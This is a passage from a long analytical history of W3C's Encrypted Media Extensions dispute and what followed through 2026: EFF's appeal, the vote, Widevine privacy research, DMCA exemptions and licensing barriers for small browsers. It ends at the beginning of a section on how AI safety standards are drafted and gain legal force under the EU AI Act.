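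Berners-Lee wrote that he was in "total agreement" with the concern but considered it a problem with DRM and copyright law, and therefore out of scope. He suggested that anyone who distributed an encrypted film should deposit an unencrypted copy with copyright libraries. This would serve archives better than a covenant, which would not have stopped a studio outside the working group from suing. But only legislatures could require deposits, while W3C could have asked its own members to agree to a covenant.

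Two of EFF's objections, both raised by Doctorow, did not fit neatly under any of the seven headings, and W3C did not answer them separately. One concerned people in poorer countries who saved on expensive mobile data by downloading videos to watch later. The other concerned films that are out of copyright or that their makers have licensed for free use.

### Whether browser makers would have done it anyway

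Most of these answers relied on an argument that W3C had used since 2013 and that Berners-Lee restated in February. He wrote that if W3C did not recommend EME, browser makers "would just make it outside W3C", and film companies could turn to their own apps or devices. He compared W3C's position to that of King Canute, who in legend showed his courtiers that he could not command the tide.

He then argued that EME was better for users than most of the alternatives. A company that sells a DVD never learns whether the buyer watches it. With EME, the company learns that the user unlocked the film, but the browser can keep the DRM component from reporting more. An app can report every pause, and on an open operating system it might install spyware, as Sony's music CDs once did.

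Strong evidence supported the first part of the argument. Streaming Media reported that browsers had already used EME for at least two years, and quoted the writer Sander Saares, who thought EME survived "at the mercy of browsers, not the other way around".

Critics replied that W3C's approval still mattered. The Free Software Foundation, quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Challenges Tim Berners-Lee On DRM*, conceded that a refusal could not immediately stop DRM but thought it could weaken DRM "in the court of public opinion". EFF later wrote that W3C had given the project "its patent pool, its staff support, and its moral authority".

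EFF probably overstated the importance of the patents. It argued that overlapping patents made interoperable DRM extremely hard to create, and that W3C was the only place where the main patent holders would promise not to enforce them. But the promise covered only the interface, not the DRM systems behind it. The companies benefited from a shared interface that no participant could later charge them for, but they might have been able to arrange that among themselves.

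The evidence for the value of W3C's staff and name is better, and much of it comes from EME's supporters. When W3C published the standard, Watson of Netflix said the technology had been "greatly improved at the W3C". ATSC, which writes standards for broadcast television, said it had built EME into two of its own documents. The Just Net Coalition, an alliance of groups concerned with internet governance and social justice, quoted the internet pioneer Louis Pouzin as saying that lobbies could ignore standards in their own products but wanted "the guarantee of a reputable standard institution".

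Even if Berners-Lee was right that DRM would have reached browsers anyway, W3C could still have had something to bargain with, as his critics argued. The companies would have accepted a covenant only if W3C's contribution was worth more to them than the right to sue. By 2017 it almost certainly was not. W3C's position was stronger in 2013, before most browsers had shipped EME, but it did not ask for a covenant then. Bargaining would also have carried a risk for users, because W3C would have had to threaten to withhold the privacy improvements it thought they needed.

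The Just Net Coalition went further in an open letter of April 2017, telling Berners-Lee to let the films leave the web. It argued that the web was meant for sharing among equals, and that companies preferred it to apps because apps put them at a disadvantage. The coalition warned that if W3C gave in, it would enable "a new form of digital colonialism" that locked away knowledge from those least able to pay. At a minimum, the coalition wanted browsers to ask users before turning on DRM, and it wanted the protection of EFF's covenant. Bollow (2017), its co-convener, reported endorsements from 25 organizations and 189 individuals. The coalition's position was more consistent than some objections because it accepted that viewers might lose films in their browsers. The letter did not show that those viewers, many of whom had chosen to pay for Netflix, would agree.

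The coalition was supporting UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Frank La Rue, an assistant director-general there, had written to W3C about EME. According to APC, a network that promotes internet access and rights, he feared excessive control over information and new security weaknesses in browsers. The coalition added that he expected censorship to move from the network into the browser.

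W3C (2017) replied in April that people who wanted to keep films off the web were themselves violating the principle that the web should hold everything. It said that without EME, film companies would abandon the web for apps, which could spy on users more easily. It also noted that another UN agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization, had been a driving force behind laws like the DMCA. This last point was fair, but it did not address the fear of censorship. A government that controlled a license server could make a film unplayable even for people who had already downloaded it. The added danger is smaller with ordinary streaming, because the government could order the service to remove the film anyway.

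### The appeal

EFF appealed on July 12. It argued that W3C had never asked its members for consensus on a covenant, so Berners-Lee had no proper basis for overruling the many members who wanted one. It also argued that the three advantages W3C claimed for EME (privacy, accessibility and fair competition) all depended on people being free to bypass the DRM. For example, it said that no one could rely on a sandbox unless outsiders were able to test it.

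Boing Boing's *EFF has appealed the W3C's decision to make DRM for the web* (2017) reports that Doctorow withdrew the appeal after a day because he was about to teach a week-long workshop and wanted time to gather support. He planned to file it again afterwards. On July 31, Mercier (2017) announced that more than the required 5% of members had asked for a vote, which would start in mid-August and last four weeks.

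EFF had wanted W3C to ask whether members should negotiate a covenant before EME became a standard. Mercier instead announced a vote in which members could approve the decision to publish EME, reject it or abstain. This followed from W3C's rules on appeals, but a member who wanted both the standard and the covenant had no good option. That member could approve and give up the covenant, or reject and risk the standard. Members knew only that W3C would hold "further conversation" about what to do next if they rejected the decision.

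The ballot was secret, as W3C's reviews were by default. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* reported that W3C had asked members whether it could disclose their votes and that all had declined. Doctorow said that to his knowledge W3C had not asked, and that EFF would gladly have agreed. He also said W3C's leaders had censured EFF for revealing even the approximate proportions of an earlier vote. Secrecy can protect a small member from pressure by a large one, but here it also prevented the public from knowing how browser makers, studios or universities had voted unless a member disclosed its vote.

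### What the vote showed

W3C (2017) announced the result on September 18, the day it published EME as a Recommendation. The table compares the vote counts with the 185 ballots cast and with the 475 members W3C had in July.

| Choice | Members | Share of ballots | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the decision | 108 | 58.4% | 22.7% |
| Reject it | 57 | 30.8% | 12.0% |
| Abstain | 20 | 10.8% | 4.2% |
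| Did not vote | 290 | – | 61.1% |

Turnout was therefore about 39%. The membership figure is slightly uncertain because W3C said only "more than 400" in its announcement, but even with 400 members, turnout would have been 46% and support 27% of the membership.

EME's supporters won clearly under the rules. They had almost two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, and would still have won if all 20 abstainers had voted against them. This was the first such vote in W3C's history, and EFF had a strong incentive to bring out its supporters, but its side lost by 51 votes.

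The result was still far from consensus as W3C defined it. Opposition was also wider than earlier counts suggested. EFF had cited about 20 opposing members in 2016 and Hall had cited 23 objections in June 2017, but 57 members voted to overturn the Director's decision. Halpin wrote that the members' review that spring had been "nearly tied", but he is the only source for this, and W3C kept the totals confidential.

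Most of W3C's members did not vote, so the result does not show whether a majority supported or opposed EME. Many of the 290 non-voters probably had no stake in online video, and others may have been content to leave the matter to Berners-Lee. The vote also does not show how many members wanted a covenant. Some of the 108 that voted for EME may have liked the idea but not enough to block the standard, while some of the 57 that voted against it may have opposed DRM with or without a covenant. Each member had one vote, so the totals do not reflect how many people used a member's browser or how many people a charity represented.

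### Who took part in the working group

The members who voted were a much broader body than the group that wrote EME. Halpin counted 273 participants in that group, 70 of them experts whom W3C had invited as individuals. He left the invited experts out of his percentages, which therefore describe about 203 people:

- Browser and DRM makers supplied 53%.
- Civil society supplied 4%, or about eight people.
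- Accessibility experts supplied another 4%.
- Trade associations that favored DRM also supplied 4%.

66% of the participants came from the United States and Europe and 33% from Asia, with nobody from India or Africa. Halpin also counted 3,427 emails on the group's list, with peaks when civil-society participants tried to stop EME from advancing.

Halpin called these numbers preliminary and said a more careful analysis was coming. He also opposed EME, and he had to decide which category each participant belonged in. Not all of his findings favor his own side, since he put civil society level with the pro-DRM trade associations and described EFF as active in bursts. The count leaves out the invited experts, who made up a quarter of the group and whose backgrounds he had not yet analyzed, so it could be skewed in either direction.

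A head count is also a poor measure of influence. A large company could send several engineers to a group, while EFF could make itself heard with one persistent representative. The imbalance in numbers probably mattered most when the chair had to judge whether the group agreed. Cotton cited the group's lack of consensus as one reason for closing the 2016 objections, and more than half of the participants Halpin classified worked for makers of browsers or DRM.

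Cost explains some of the imbalance. The Just Net Coalition told Berners-Lee that most of its members could not afford W3C's fees or the travel to its meetings. Outsiders could comment without paying, but they could not vote. The coalition and gvlx both commented, and W3C answered the substance of their objections.

### EFF's resignation and Jaffe's defense

EFF resigned on the day W3C published the standard. In an open letter, Doctorow wrote that a core of EME's supporters had imposed its will on an organization that was supposed to work by consensus. He accused W3C's leaders of treating EME as something "one side of the debate" could decide, and said that Berners-Lee had personally overridden every objection. He wrote that browsers used by billions of people now contained code nobody could legally audit, and that media companies could sue people who adapted video for disabled viewers.

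Doctorow also wrote that many members' representatives had told him privately that EME was a terrible idea and that they wished their employers were on the other side. Nobody can check this, though engineers plausibly disliked DRM more than their companies did.

Parts of the letter are too strong. Berners-Lee refused EFF's main demand but had the text clarified in response to some objections, and there were some lawful ways to study DRM. The letter also made the covenant sound milder than it was. According to EFF, members could still have used anti-circumvention law "in combination with another cause of action", such as copyright infringement, but the text EFF published in 2016 had no such exception. That exception would have answered much of the worry about piracy, and EFF might have done better to put it in writing while members were still negotiating.

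Jaffe defended the process the same day in W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate*. He called the debate one of the most divisive in W3C's history but thought it had shown the organization "in its best light". He wrote that W3C had not created DRM or the DMCA, and that a conflict over films was bound to reach W3C once films moved to the web. In his view, the participants had argued passionately but respectfully, and critics had improved the specification's security, privacy and accessibility even though they had not won their covenant. He wrote that "all voices were heard", that W3C had paused several times to look for suggestions, and that Berners-Lee had answered every objection in detail.

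He was right that the critics had an effect, since their objections led to the collected rules for CDMs and the clearer text on captions. The next day, Mercier (2017) told an angry correspondent that W3C's rules required a wide review in which the general public could comment. By that standard the process had worked, since W3C had published its reasons and let the members vote on them.

But EFF objected to who had the power to decide, and a fair hearing did not address that objection. The companies had no need to compromise, however long W3C let the debate run. Jaffe acknowledged that EME's supporters had wanted "a faster decision with less drama" and that its critics had wanted a covenant. The standard came later than its supporters had hoped and without a covenant.

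## What happened after the vote, 2017–2026

Both sides had made testable predictions by the time W3C published EME. EFF expected companies to use anti-circumvention law against researchers and new browsers to depend on a few DRM vendors. Berners-Lee expected EME to protect viewers' privacy better than apps would, and thought small and open-source browsers could cope with it.

### Researchers and lawsuits

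In May 2019, twenty months after the vote, EME's critics were still waiting for the first legal case against a researcher. Boing Boing's *How DRM has permitted Google to have an "open source" browser* (2019) told readers to "wait for the next shoe to drop". Widevine, Google's DRM system, was becoming part of nearly every browser, so a flaw in it could harm billions of people, and anyone who revealed one still risked legal action under the DMCA.

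In *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022), Patat, Sabt and Fouque presented what they called the first thorough analysis of the Widevine protocol, through which the CDM gets its keys. The three worked at the University of Rennes in France and reported their findings to Google, Widevine and Netflix. In a later paper on browsers, they described how vendors had responded and mentioned no legal threat. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023), a review of the field, counted 53 entries for Widevine and PlayReady since 2014 in the main public database of software flaws.

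So the standard did not end research on CDMs. It is harder to tell whether the law deterred some of it, because a researcher who drops a project on a lawyer's advice publishes nothing, and a company that can stop the work with a letter has no reason to sue. Nobody sued Niels Ferguson over HDCP in 2001, but he still withheld his results. The 53 entries don't settle the question either, since a vendor's own staff may have found some of the flaws.

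Researchers' remarks suggest that the law did keep some people from studying DRM. The 2023 review stated that the DMCA had restricted analysis of DRM systems until the US government widened an exemption in 2018. The Rennes team also blamed section 1201 for the shortage of public work on Widevine. Their 2022 paper stressed that they had acted in good faith, as the DMCA's exemptions require. They worked in France, where an American exemption does not change the law, so they evidently thought an American claim could reach them.

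These are opinions about why other people did not act, and Widevine's secrecy and difficulty may also have deterred researchers. EFF's argument was more specific. Google bought Widevine in 2010, but according to EFF no independent researcher closely examined how well it protected films until 2016, when David Livshits of Ben-Gurion University found that it was easy to defeat. EFF suggested that Livshits could do this because Israel, unusually, does not ban breaking DRM. But the 2016 disclosure came from researchers in Israel and Germany, and Germany does ban it.

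### The wider US exemption

The position of researchers in the United States improved after 2017 through exemptions that the Librarian of Congress grants every three years. W3C had no part in this. The first exemption for general security research, which Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015) quotes, covered computer programs on a device that the researcher had lawfully acquired. The research had to be in good faith and break no other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

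In October 2018 the Librarian of Congress widened the DMCA exemption for security research. The new text, quoted in Durusau's *DMCA Exemptions* (2018), also covered programs on a computer or network whose owner or operator had given permission. According to its *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had helped win the changes for the computer scientists Alex Halderman and Edward Felten, whose paper the music industry had delayed in 2001. The clinic worked with CDT, where Joseph Lorenzo Hall had written the last compromise that W3C's members rejected.

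The next round, in 2021, confirmed that security research included research on privacy, according to GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021). In 2024 the Register of Copyrights recommended renewing every exemption for which someone had filed a renewal petition, as Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201* reported. (The Copyright Office refused a new exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).)

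The exemption in some ways protects researchers in the United States better than the covenant would have. It suspends the ban on circumvention itself, so it also protects them from prosecutors and from film studios that never joined W3C, and it doesn't depend on any company's consent. W3C's staff had said in 2017 that the best remedy was to change the law, and U.S. law did become more favorable to security research.

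The exemption still has the gaps EFF pointed out in 2016, since it does not cover tools or apply outside the United States. It is also limited to locks on computer programs. A CDM is a program, but it is also the lock on a film, so a company could argue that a researcher who got through to the film had gone beyond the exemption.

The exemption is also temporary, although renewal has become routine. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that the office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and announced on October 28, 2026, that the Register intended to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions from October 2027 to October 2030. The exception was the exemption for repairing medical devices, which drew what the office considered meaningful opposition. Its supporters must now argue for it again with new evidence. The same could happen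 to the security exemption in any later round, whereas participants could not have withdrawn from the covenant.

### Green v. Department of Justice

EFF also tried to have the courts strike down section 1201. In 2016 it sued the US government on behalf of Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist who had supported the covenant, and Andrew Huang, an inventor who wanted to sell a device for saving and editing streamed video. The final opinion of the federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit, 2024) recounts Green's statement that fear of liability had kept him from investigating certain devices and from selling a book about circumvention, and had discouraged him from telling others about flaws. This is direct testimony that the law deterred a well-known researcher, though as a plaintiff he needed to show that it had harmed him.

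In 2019 a district judge dismissed the challenge to the law as a whole but let each man argue that it violated his own freedom of speech. By then Green had obtained the 2018 exemption. He stopped pressing his claim about circumvention, and in 2021 the judge found that selling his book would not break the ban on tools. Huang had no exemption, and the appeals court ruled in 2022 that he was unlikely to win because his device would "eviscerate virtually every single video content delivery protection system".

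The two men then dropped their individual claims and appealed the dismissal of the broader challenge. They argued first that section 1201 was overbroad, meaning that its unconstitutional applications were far out of proportion to its lawful ones. On August 2, 2024, the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument, holding that the law mainly regulates conduct and has many applications that the plaintiffs did not dispute, such as stopping people from hacking into a music service to listen for free. It added that someone who wants to make fair use of a film has no constitutional right to break a digital lock to get at it.

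The plaintiffs also argued that the exemption process turned the Librarian into a censor, because people had to ask permission before they could speak. The court rejected this too, and remarked that exemptions might even reduce uncertainty, because they identify lawful acts in advance, while courts decide fair use case by case and after the fact.

EFF had told W3C's members that settling such questions in court could take up to a decade. This case took eight years and ended without a ruling on whether the government may apply section 1201 to a security researcher. Green's exemption helped him but removed the best chance of such a ruling.

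The outcome was worse for people who build rival players. Huang's device resembled the recorder for streamed films that EFF had tried and failed to protect through the covenant at W3C, and he lost in court. One possible remaining argument is that section 1201 covers only circumvention that has a reasonable relationship to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit read the law that way in 2004, but no other appeals court has adopted that reading, and the D.C. Circuit expressed no opinion on it because the plaintiffs had not raised it. EFF's later version of the covenant, which let a company use section 1201 only alongside some other legal claim, would have had a similar effect by agreement.

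### Whether browsers kept EME's privacy rules

Berners-Lee had argued that browsers could protect privacy by putting the DRM code in a sandbox. But W3C's test suite did not check the specification's privacy rules, and nobody seems to have tested browsers against them systematically until 2023, when *Your DRM Can Watch You Too* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque) examined browsers that used Widevine.

The three researchers chose six desktop browsers and nine for Android phones. Both versions of Tor and the Android version of Brave turned out not to support EME, which left twelve. The study focused on the Client ID, a block of data that Widevine puts into each license request. It describes the device and its software and includes a certificate that the license server uses to protect the key it sends back. EME recommends encrypting any data that could identify a user, and Widevine has a "privacy mode"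 that does this. The researchers ran the same playback sequence in each browser and asked three questions:

- Did the browser encrypt the Client ID in the first license request?
- Did it also encrypt the ID when it renewed a license?
- Did it treat licenses stored for offline viewing like cookies, so that blocking or clearing cookies also blocked or cleared them?

| Browsers | ID encrypted in first request | ID encrypted in renewals | Stored licenses treated like cookies |
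|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop Chrome, Edge and Opera | On Windows and macOS, but not Linux | No | Yes |
| Desktop Firefox and Brave | On Windows and macOS, but not Linux | No | Stored no licenses |
| Android Chrome and Edge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Android Opera and Samsung Internet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Android Firefox, Firefox Focus and Ghostery | No | No | Stored no licenses |

Only Chrome and Edge on Android passed all three tests. Firefox Focus and Ghostery, which are advertised as protecting against tracking, did worse than Chrome because they never turned on the privacy mode.

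The privacy risk depended on the device. Every desktop computer with the same version of the CDM had the same certificate, so a website that read the ID could learn the operating system and processor type but not single out one user. On Android, each device had its own certificate. The researchers collected IDs from 317 physical phones and 18,101 simulated ones and could tell all of them apart. When they deleted a phone's certificate and had the phone request another, it received the same one, even in a test that followed one phone for two years. Any website with permission to use DRM could therefore still recognize someone using Firefox on Android after they had cleared every cookie.

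Stored licenses created a smaller problem because a website could recognize a returning user by checking for a license from an earlier visit. No other site could read that license, but in Opera and Samsung Internet on Android it remained after the user cleared cookies and site data. None of the browsers that stored licenses listed them in their storage settings.

The findings support Halpin's demand that browsers ask before they turn on DRM. Chrome and the browsers that share its code allowed every website to use DRM by default, so users had no sign that a page was using it. Firefox asked for permission for each site on Android, but on the desktop, a user who agreed once had agreed for every site. The "Allow" button was already selected. A prompt like this would technically meet Halpin's demand without giving users much control.

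The study also exposes a weakness in the sandbox argument. Even a sandboxed CDM has to send license requests, and W3C had required these to pass through the web page, so the website could read any ID in them that was not encrypted. Mozilla had promised separate identifiers for each site in 2014 as part of its design for Adobe's CDM. Firefox on Android used the phone's Widevine component instead and did not give users the same protection.

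Encrypting the ID would not have hidden it from streaming services that have an agreement with Widevine. They can decrypt it, so on Android they receive a lasting identifier for the device. Berners-Lee had suggested that under EME a company would learn little more than that the user had unlocked the film. Subscribers have usually logged in to Netflix, so it learns less from the identifier than a stranger would, but it may still be able to link accounts used on the same phone. Patat and colleagues also found that Netflix and Disney+ added their own data to some license messages. Netflix's addition included the film's ID and a device number, and neither the browser nor the user could control it.

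The researchers concluded that W3C's claims of "greater privacy" were "red herrings". That goes further than their evidence, because they did not compare EME with plug-ins or apps, as W3C's claim did. One detail in the paper favors W3C, which is that an Android app can read a second Widevine identifier, unique to the device, that a web page cannot reach. The study does refute the idea that EME's rules protected users by themselves, because the privacy guidance was not binding and most of the browsers failed to follow part of it.

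The study has other limitations, including that it covered only Widevine and so did not examine Safari. It tested browser versions from around the start of 2023, and most of the devices were simulated. It showed what a website could do with the ID, but not that any website had done it. The closest example in the paper is Reddit, which in 2020 checked which DRM systems visitors' browsers supported. This information adds a little to a profile of the browser but rarely identifies a person.

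### How the vendors responded

The Rennes researchers reported the problems to the companies before publishing. Mozilla investigated, released a patch, paid a bug bounty and thanked the team in its public list of contributors. Chrome's EME team expressed concern about the unencrypted renewals and confirmed that the fault was in the Widevine CDM. The researchers then reported the fault to Widevine, which also belongs to Google, and were still discussing it when the paper came out.

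Mozilla responded as Watson of Netflix had predicted. He had argued that browser makers had strong reasons to protect their users and that companies with reward programs would not threaten the people who took part in them. But Mozilla could fix its problem because the fault lay in how Firefox used Widevine. Only Google can change the CDM, so no outside browser maker could fix the renewals.

The team was also likely to get a friendly reception because it reported its findings privately and had no dispute with the companies over when to publish. Its experience is therefore weak evidence of how a vendor would treat someone who published at once. It also doesn't resolve the TAG's 2017 concern about products that collect data by design. The missing encryption looks like an oversight, but Widevine deliberately gives each Android device a unique certificate, and the paper gives no indication that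 Google planned to change that.

### Licenses for small browsers

A case soon tested EFF's prediction about new browsers. Samuel Maddock had spent two years writing Metastream, an open-source browser that let people in different places watch the same video in sync. Each viewer's copy played its own stream and shared only the timing. Metastream used code from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. To play films from Netflix or Hulu, it needed a CDM, and as far as Maddock knew, Widevine was the only one available to him.

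In *I tried creating a web browser, and Google blocked me* (2019), Maddock described asking Google for a license to use Widevine, its DRM, in his browser. He waited four months and heard back only after another browser company contacted someone at Widevine for him. Google then refused, and Maddock understood that it would not allow its DRM in an open-source project. He could abandon the desktop browser or turn it into an extension with fewer features, which he would have had to distribute through Google's own store.

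Maddock looked into the alternatives in a second post, *The End of Indie Web Browsers*. Microsoft at least published a 22-day timetable for PlayReady, but it charged $10,000 upfront and a royalty of $0.35 on each copy of software sold to users. He could find no open licensing program for Apple's FairPlay. He also listed other small projects with the same problem, three of which had received no answer from Widevine. W3C had said that anyone could develop a CDM better suited to free software. Maddock replied that writing one was the smaller part of the job, because film distributors would also have to trust it.

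These are one developer's accounts, and the list relied partly on what other projects told him. But he published his emails with Widevine, and a larger company had a similar complaint. Brian Bondy, a co-founder of Brave, said that small browsers were "at the mercy of Google" and that Google was stalling his company without giving a reason. Brave eventually got Widevine. Berners-Lee had said in 2017 that some newcomers had managed to support EME, and he was right about companies with money and staff, such as Brave, but a single developer giving away open-source software had much less chance.

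By then the developer of a new browser had few CDM suppliers to choose from. Of the nine browsers in Maddock's table, seven used Widevine, including Firefox, which had started with Adobe's CDM. In January 2020 Nick Dugger took the complaint to W3C's public tracker for EME and suggested that the group petition to remove DRM from browsers, or ask Google and Microsoft to make their CDMs easier to get. In May 2025 the terms that Google kept with Chromium's source code still barred anyone from using or distributing Widevine without a separate agreement. The terms don't show how often Google now refuses such agreements, so small developers may have an easier time than Maddock did.

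It is less clear that W3C caused the problem. Google and Microsoft had put DRM into their browsers before the standard was finished, and would presumably have controlled their own CDMs even without the standard. EFF's covenant would have stopped participating companies from suing Maddock under section 1201 if he had written his own player, but it would not have made Google give him a license, and Netflix could still have refused to send his player any keys. A duty to license CDMs on equal terms, like the duty in W3C's patent policy, would have helped him more, but neither side had proposed one.

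### Whether EME made DRM systems work alike

The companies behind EME had also promised less fragmentation. In April 2025 the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, surveyed people who work with streaming video. The group was developing automated tests for browsers on televisions, phones and other devices, and wanted to extend them to commercial DRM. *EMI API Survey Results* (Stockhammer, 2025) reported about 25 responses, and only a small portion came from people who used EME without problems.

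Some respondents complained that DRM systems supported EME in slightly different ways, leaving out some features and adding others. Several had trouble when a stream switched between encrypted and unencrypted parts, as can happen when an advertisement interrupts a film. One wrote that Widevine and PlayReady were "being hacked constantly" and that rights owners kept demanding updates.

The survey had few respondents, and they chose whether to take part, so it cannot show how common these problems are. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The survey covered playback on devices, not whether small browsers could get a license. Still, nearly all respondents had used EME or wanted to, and most were interested in shared tests. This suggests that eight years after W3C published the standard, its users could not assume that two DRM systems would behave alike.

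W3C answered in August 2025 that its Media Working Group, which now maintains EME, would add support for mixed streams and for changing keys during playback. It invited the respondents to report problems with the specification and advised them to report faults in a particular browser to its maker.

### The Council and the second version of EME

A new dispute over EME would go through a different procedure. Under the process W3C adopted in 2023, a Council, rather than the Director, hears formal objections. The Council consists of the TAG, the Advisory Board (which W3C's members elect) and the chief executive. Berners-Lee had already been delegating such decisions to trial councils for about two years, and with the change he became Emeritus Director.

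Objectors have rarely won. W3C's index of Council decisions lists ten cases under the formal procedure. The Council overruled objections in five and upheld one, which concerned an interface for making phones vibrate. In three others, all the potential members either accepted the staff's recommendation without a full hearing or gave up their seats. In the last, the Council left the decision to the chief executive. The index links to written reports on the cases the Council heard in full, so an objector can usually read a group's reasoning rather than one man's ruling.

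The change might have helped EFF in 2017, because the TAG had found W3C's disclosure template inadequate and TAG members would have sat on the Council. But the Council can still overrule a minority, and it has no more power to make Netflix or Google sign a promise than Berners-Lee had.

The TAG returned to EME in spring 2025, when it reviewed a new charter for the Media Working Group. The minutes in W3C's *Media Working Group Charter* (2025) show that members still found the subject awkward. One called EME "a lightning rod for criticism". Another recalled that EME had been hard to judge as architecture because W3C was specifying how encrypted media passed through the browser but not what happened at either end.

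The comment they drafted described EME as "a bargain struck between the web's users and content owners", with browsers negotiating for the users. The TAG took no position on whether the bargain had been justified, but it thought users should get something valuable in return for any extension. It proposed asking whether a clear body of content would stay off the web without the new feature, and whether that content was valuable enough to outweigh EME's drawbacks. If the owners would offer the content anyway in a form less convenient for themselves, they should give users something else in exchange for the feature.

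The TAG's comment was a belated answer to Berners-Lee's 2013 question about what programmers could "ask in return" for considering DRM. It was stricter than W3C's argument for EME, which was that the films would otherwise move to apps. But the comment was advice to a working group, set no condition, and did not mention researchers. According to the minutes, the drafter had removed references to fair use and security research. One member had reminded the others that EFF had left partly because W3C did not act on the TAG's earlier statement about research.

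The TAG's comment did reach the people working on EME's second version. In minutes from May, W3C's *Media WG* (2026) records a participant saying that EME "achieves a delicate balance" and that every new feature raised a worry about upsetting it. Reviewers of the charter had feared that the group would loosen its requirements, and the group discussed a statement that it would not. It had also completed a questionnaire on security and privacy and was deciding when to ask W3C's specialist groups for a review. Most of the work was more ordinary. In June, for example, members searched the specification for requirements that earlier editors had mistakenly put in explanatory notes.

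W3C published a Working Draft of the second version on July 7, 2026 (W3C, 2026). A Working Draft is the first stage, so members will have another chance to object before the draft becomes a standard. The additions are small, and the minutes from May and June contain no discussion of a covenant.

### What became of the disclosure template

The Security Interest Group returned to W3C's 2017 template for disclosure policies after it had gone unused for years. Under the template, a company would agree not to sue researchers who met its conditions. In April 2025, Onofri (2025) asked the group in *CfC* to adopt the template and update it. He wanted it to reflect current security practice and help open-source developers comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. At the TAG's meeting a few days later, one member summarized the old document as meaning that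 companies should not sue security researchers.

The template was a model for companies that receive reports about their software. The group's first draft, which W3C announced in *Group Note Draft* in June 2026, instead explains how W3C itself handles reports about its specifications. The table compares the template with the draft's November 26, 2026, version, by Onofri and Lumini.

| | Template of March 2017 | Draft of November 2026 |
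|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | A company that adopts the policy | W3C |
| What the report concerns | Flaws in the company's products or services | Flaws in the design of a W3C specification |
| Acknowledgment | Within a reasonable time, such as 3 days | Within 3 business days, as a target |
| First assessment | Within a reasonable time, such as 10 days | Within 15 business days, as a target |
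| Publication | Usually after no more than 90 days | According to a plan that W3C works out with the researcher |
| Legal protection | The company agrees not to sue if the researcher meets the conditions | None |

The new draft is the better procedure. It gives each report a coordinator, who must keep the researcher informed and record an outcome before closing the case. It also allows publication before every affected product has a fix. The lack of a promise not to sue is understandable, because W3C does not own the browsers or the CDMs and would have little reason to sue someone for finding a mistake in a published text.

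The draft offers nothing, though, to a researcher who studies a CDM. It excludes software, which is where Patat and colleagues found their problems, and it does not mention that its predecessor dealt with lawsuits. W3C's 2017 advice that companies not use the DMCA against researchers still stands, but it is not binding. Someone who finds a flaw in Widevine today has to rely on Google's goodwill and, in the United States, on an exemption that will expire in 2027 unless the Librarian renews it.

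## How AI safety standards are written and gain legal force, 2023–2026

W3C did not need a government's approval to publish EME, and browser makers were free to ignore it. AI safety standards usually start out just as voluntary, but some gain legal force because the European Union and several American states have passed laws that rely on standards their lawmakers did not write. The people who draft and approve these standards therefore decide part of what the law requires in practice.

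### Four kinds of document

Formal standards come from bodies whose members are national standards organizations, such as Germany's DIN. Each national organization appoints experts to committees and votes on the finished text. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 this way in December 2023. It describes how an organization should manage its AI systems through policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and internal audits. Companies can pay a certifier to confirm that they follow it. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards for Europe.

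Groups of companies also write their own documents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and it publishes papers on how developers of the most capable models should test for severe risks. MLCommons, a broader consortium of companies and academics, writes benchmarks, including AILuminate, which grades chatbots on their answers to hazardous prompts. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

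The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that does not regulate AI companies, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after circulating drafts for public comment. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, writes guidance and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

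The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't fit any of these categories. Independent experts wrote it at the invitation of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and companies choose whether to sign it.

| Document | Who drafts it | Who approves it | Who may read the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | National standards bodies, by vote | Committee participants at first, others during national consultations |
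| JTC 21 standard | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | National standards bodies; the Commission decides on legal effect | Committee participants at first, anyone during the public enquiry |
| Consortium paper or benchmark | Members' staff and people they invite | The consortium | Whomever the consortium chooses |
| NIST or CAISI guidance | Agency staff | The agency | Anyone, when the agency publishes a draft for comment |
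| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, with comments from about 1,000 participants | The Commission and member states judge whether it is adequate | Anyone, because the Commission published the drafts |

### From a request to a presumption of compliance

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and run a quality management system, among other duties, but the act gives few technical details. EU product laws have worked this way since 1985, with the legislature stating "essential requirements" and standards bodies filling in the details.

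The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard for the AI Act that has completed the procedure so far, and its history illustrates each step.

1. The Commission sends a request. It asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and amended the request in June 2025, after the AI Act had become law.
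2. A committee writes a draft. A working group of JTC 21 wrote EN 18286, with an association of small businesses in the chair. Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers to explain the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies respond to it, and anyone may comment. EN 18286 reached this step on October 30, 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, an entry in an online catalogue.
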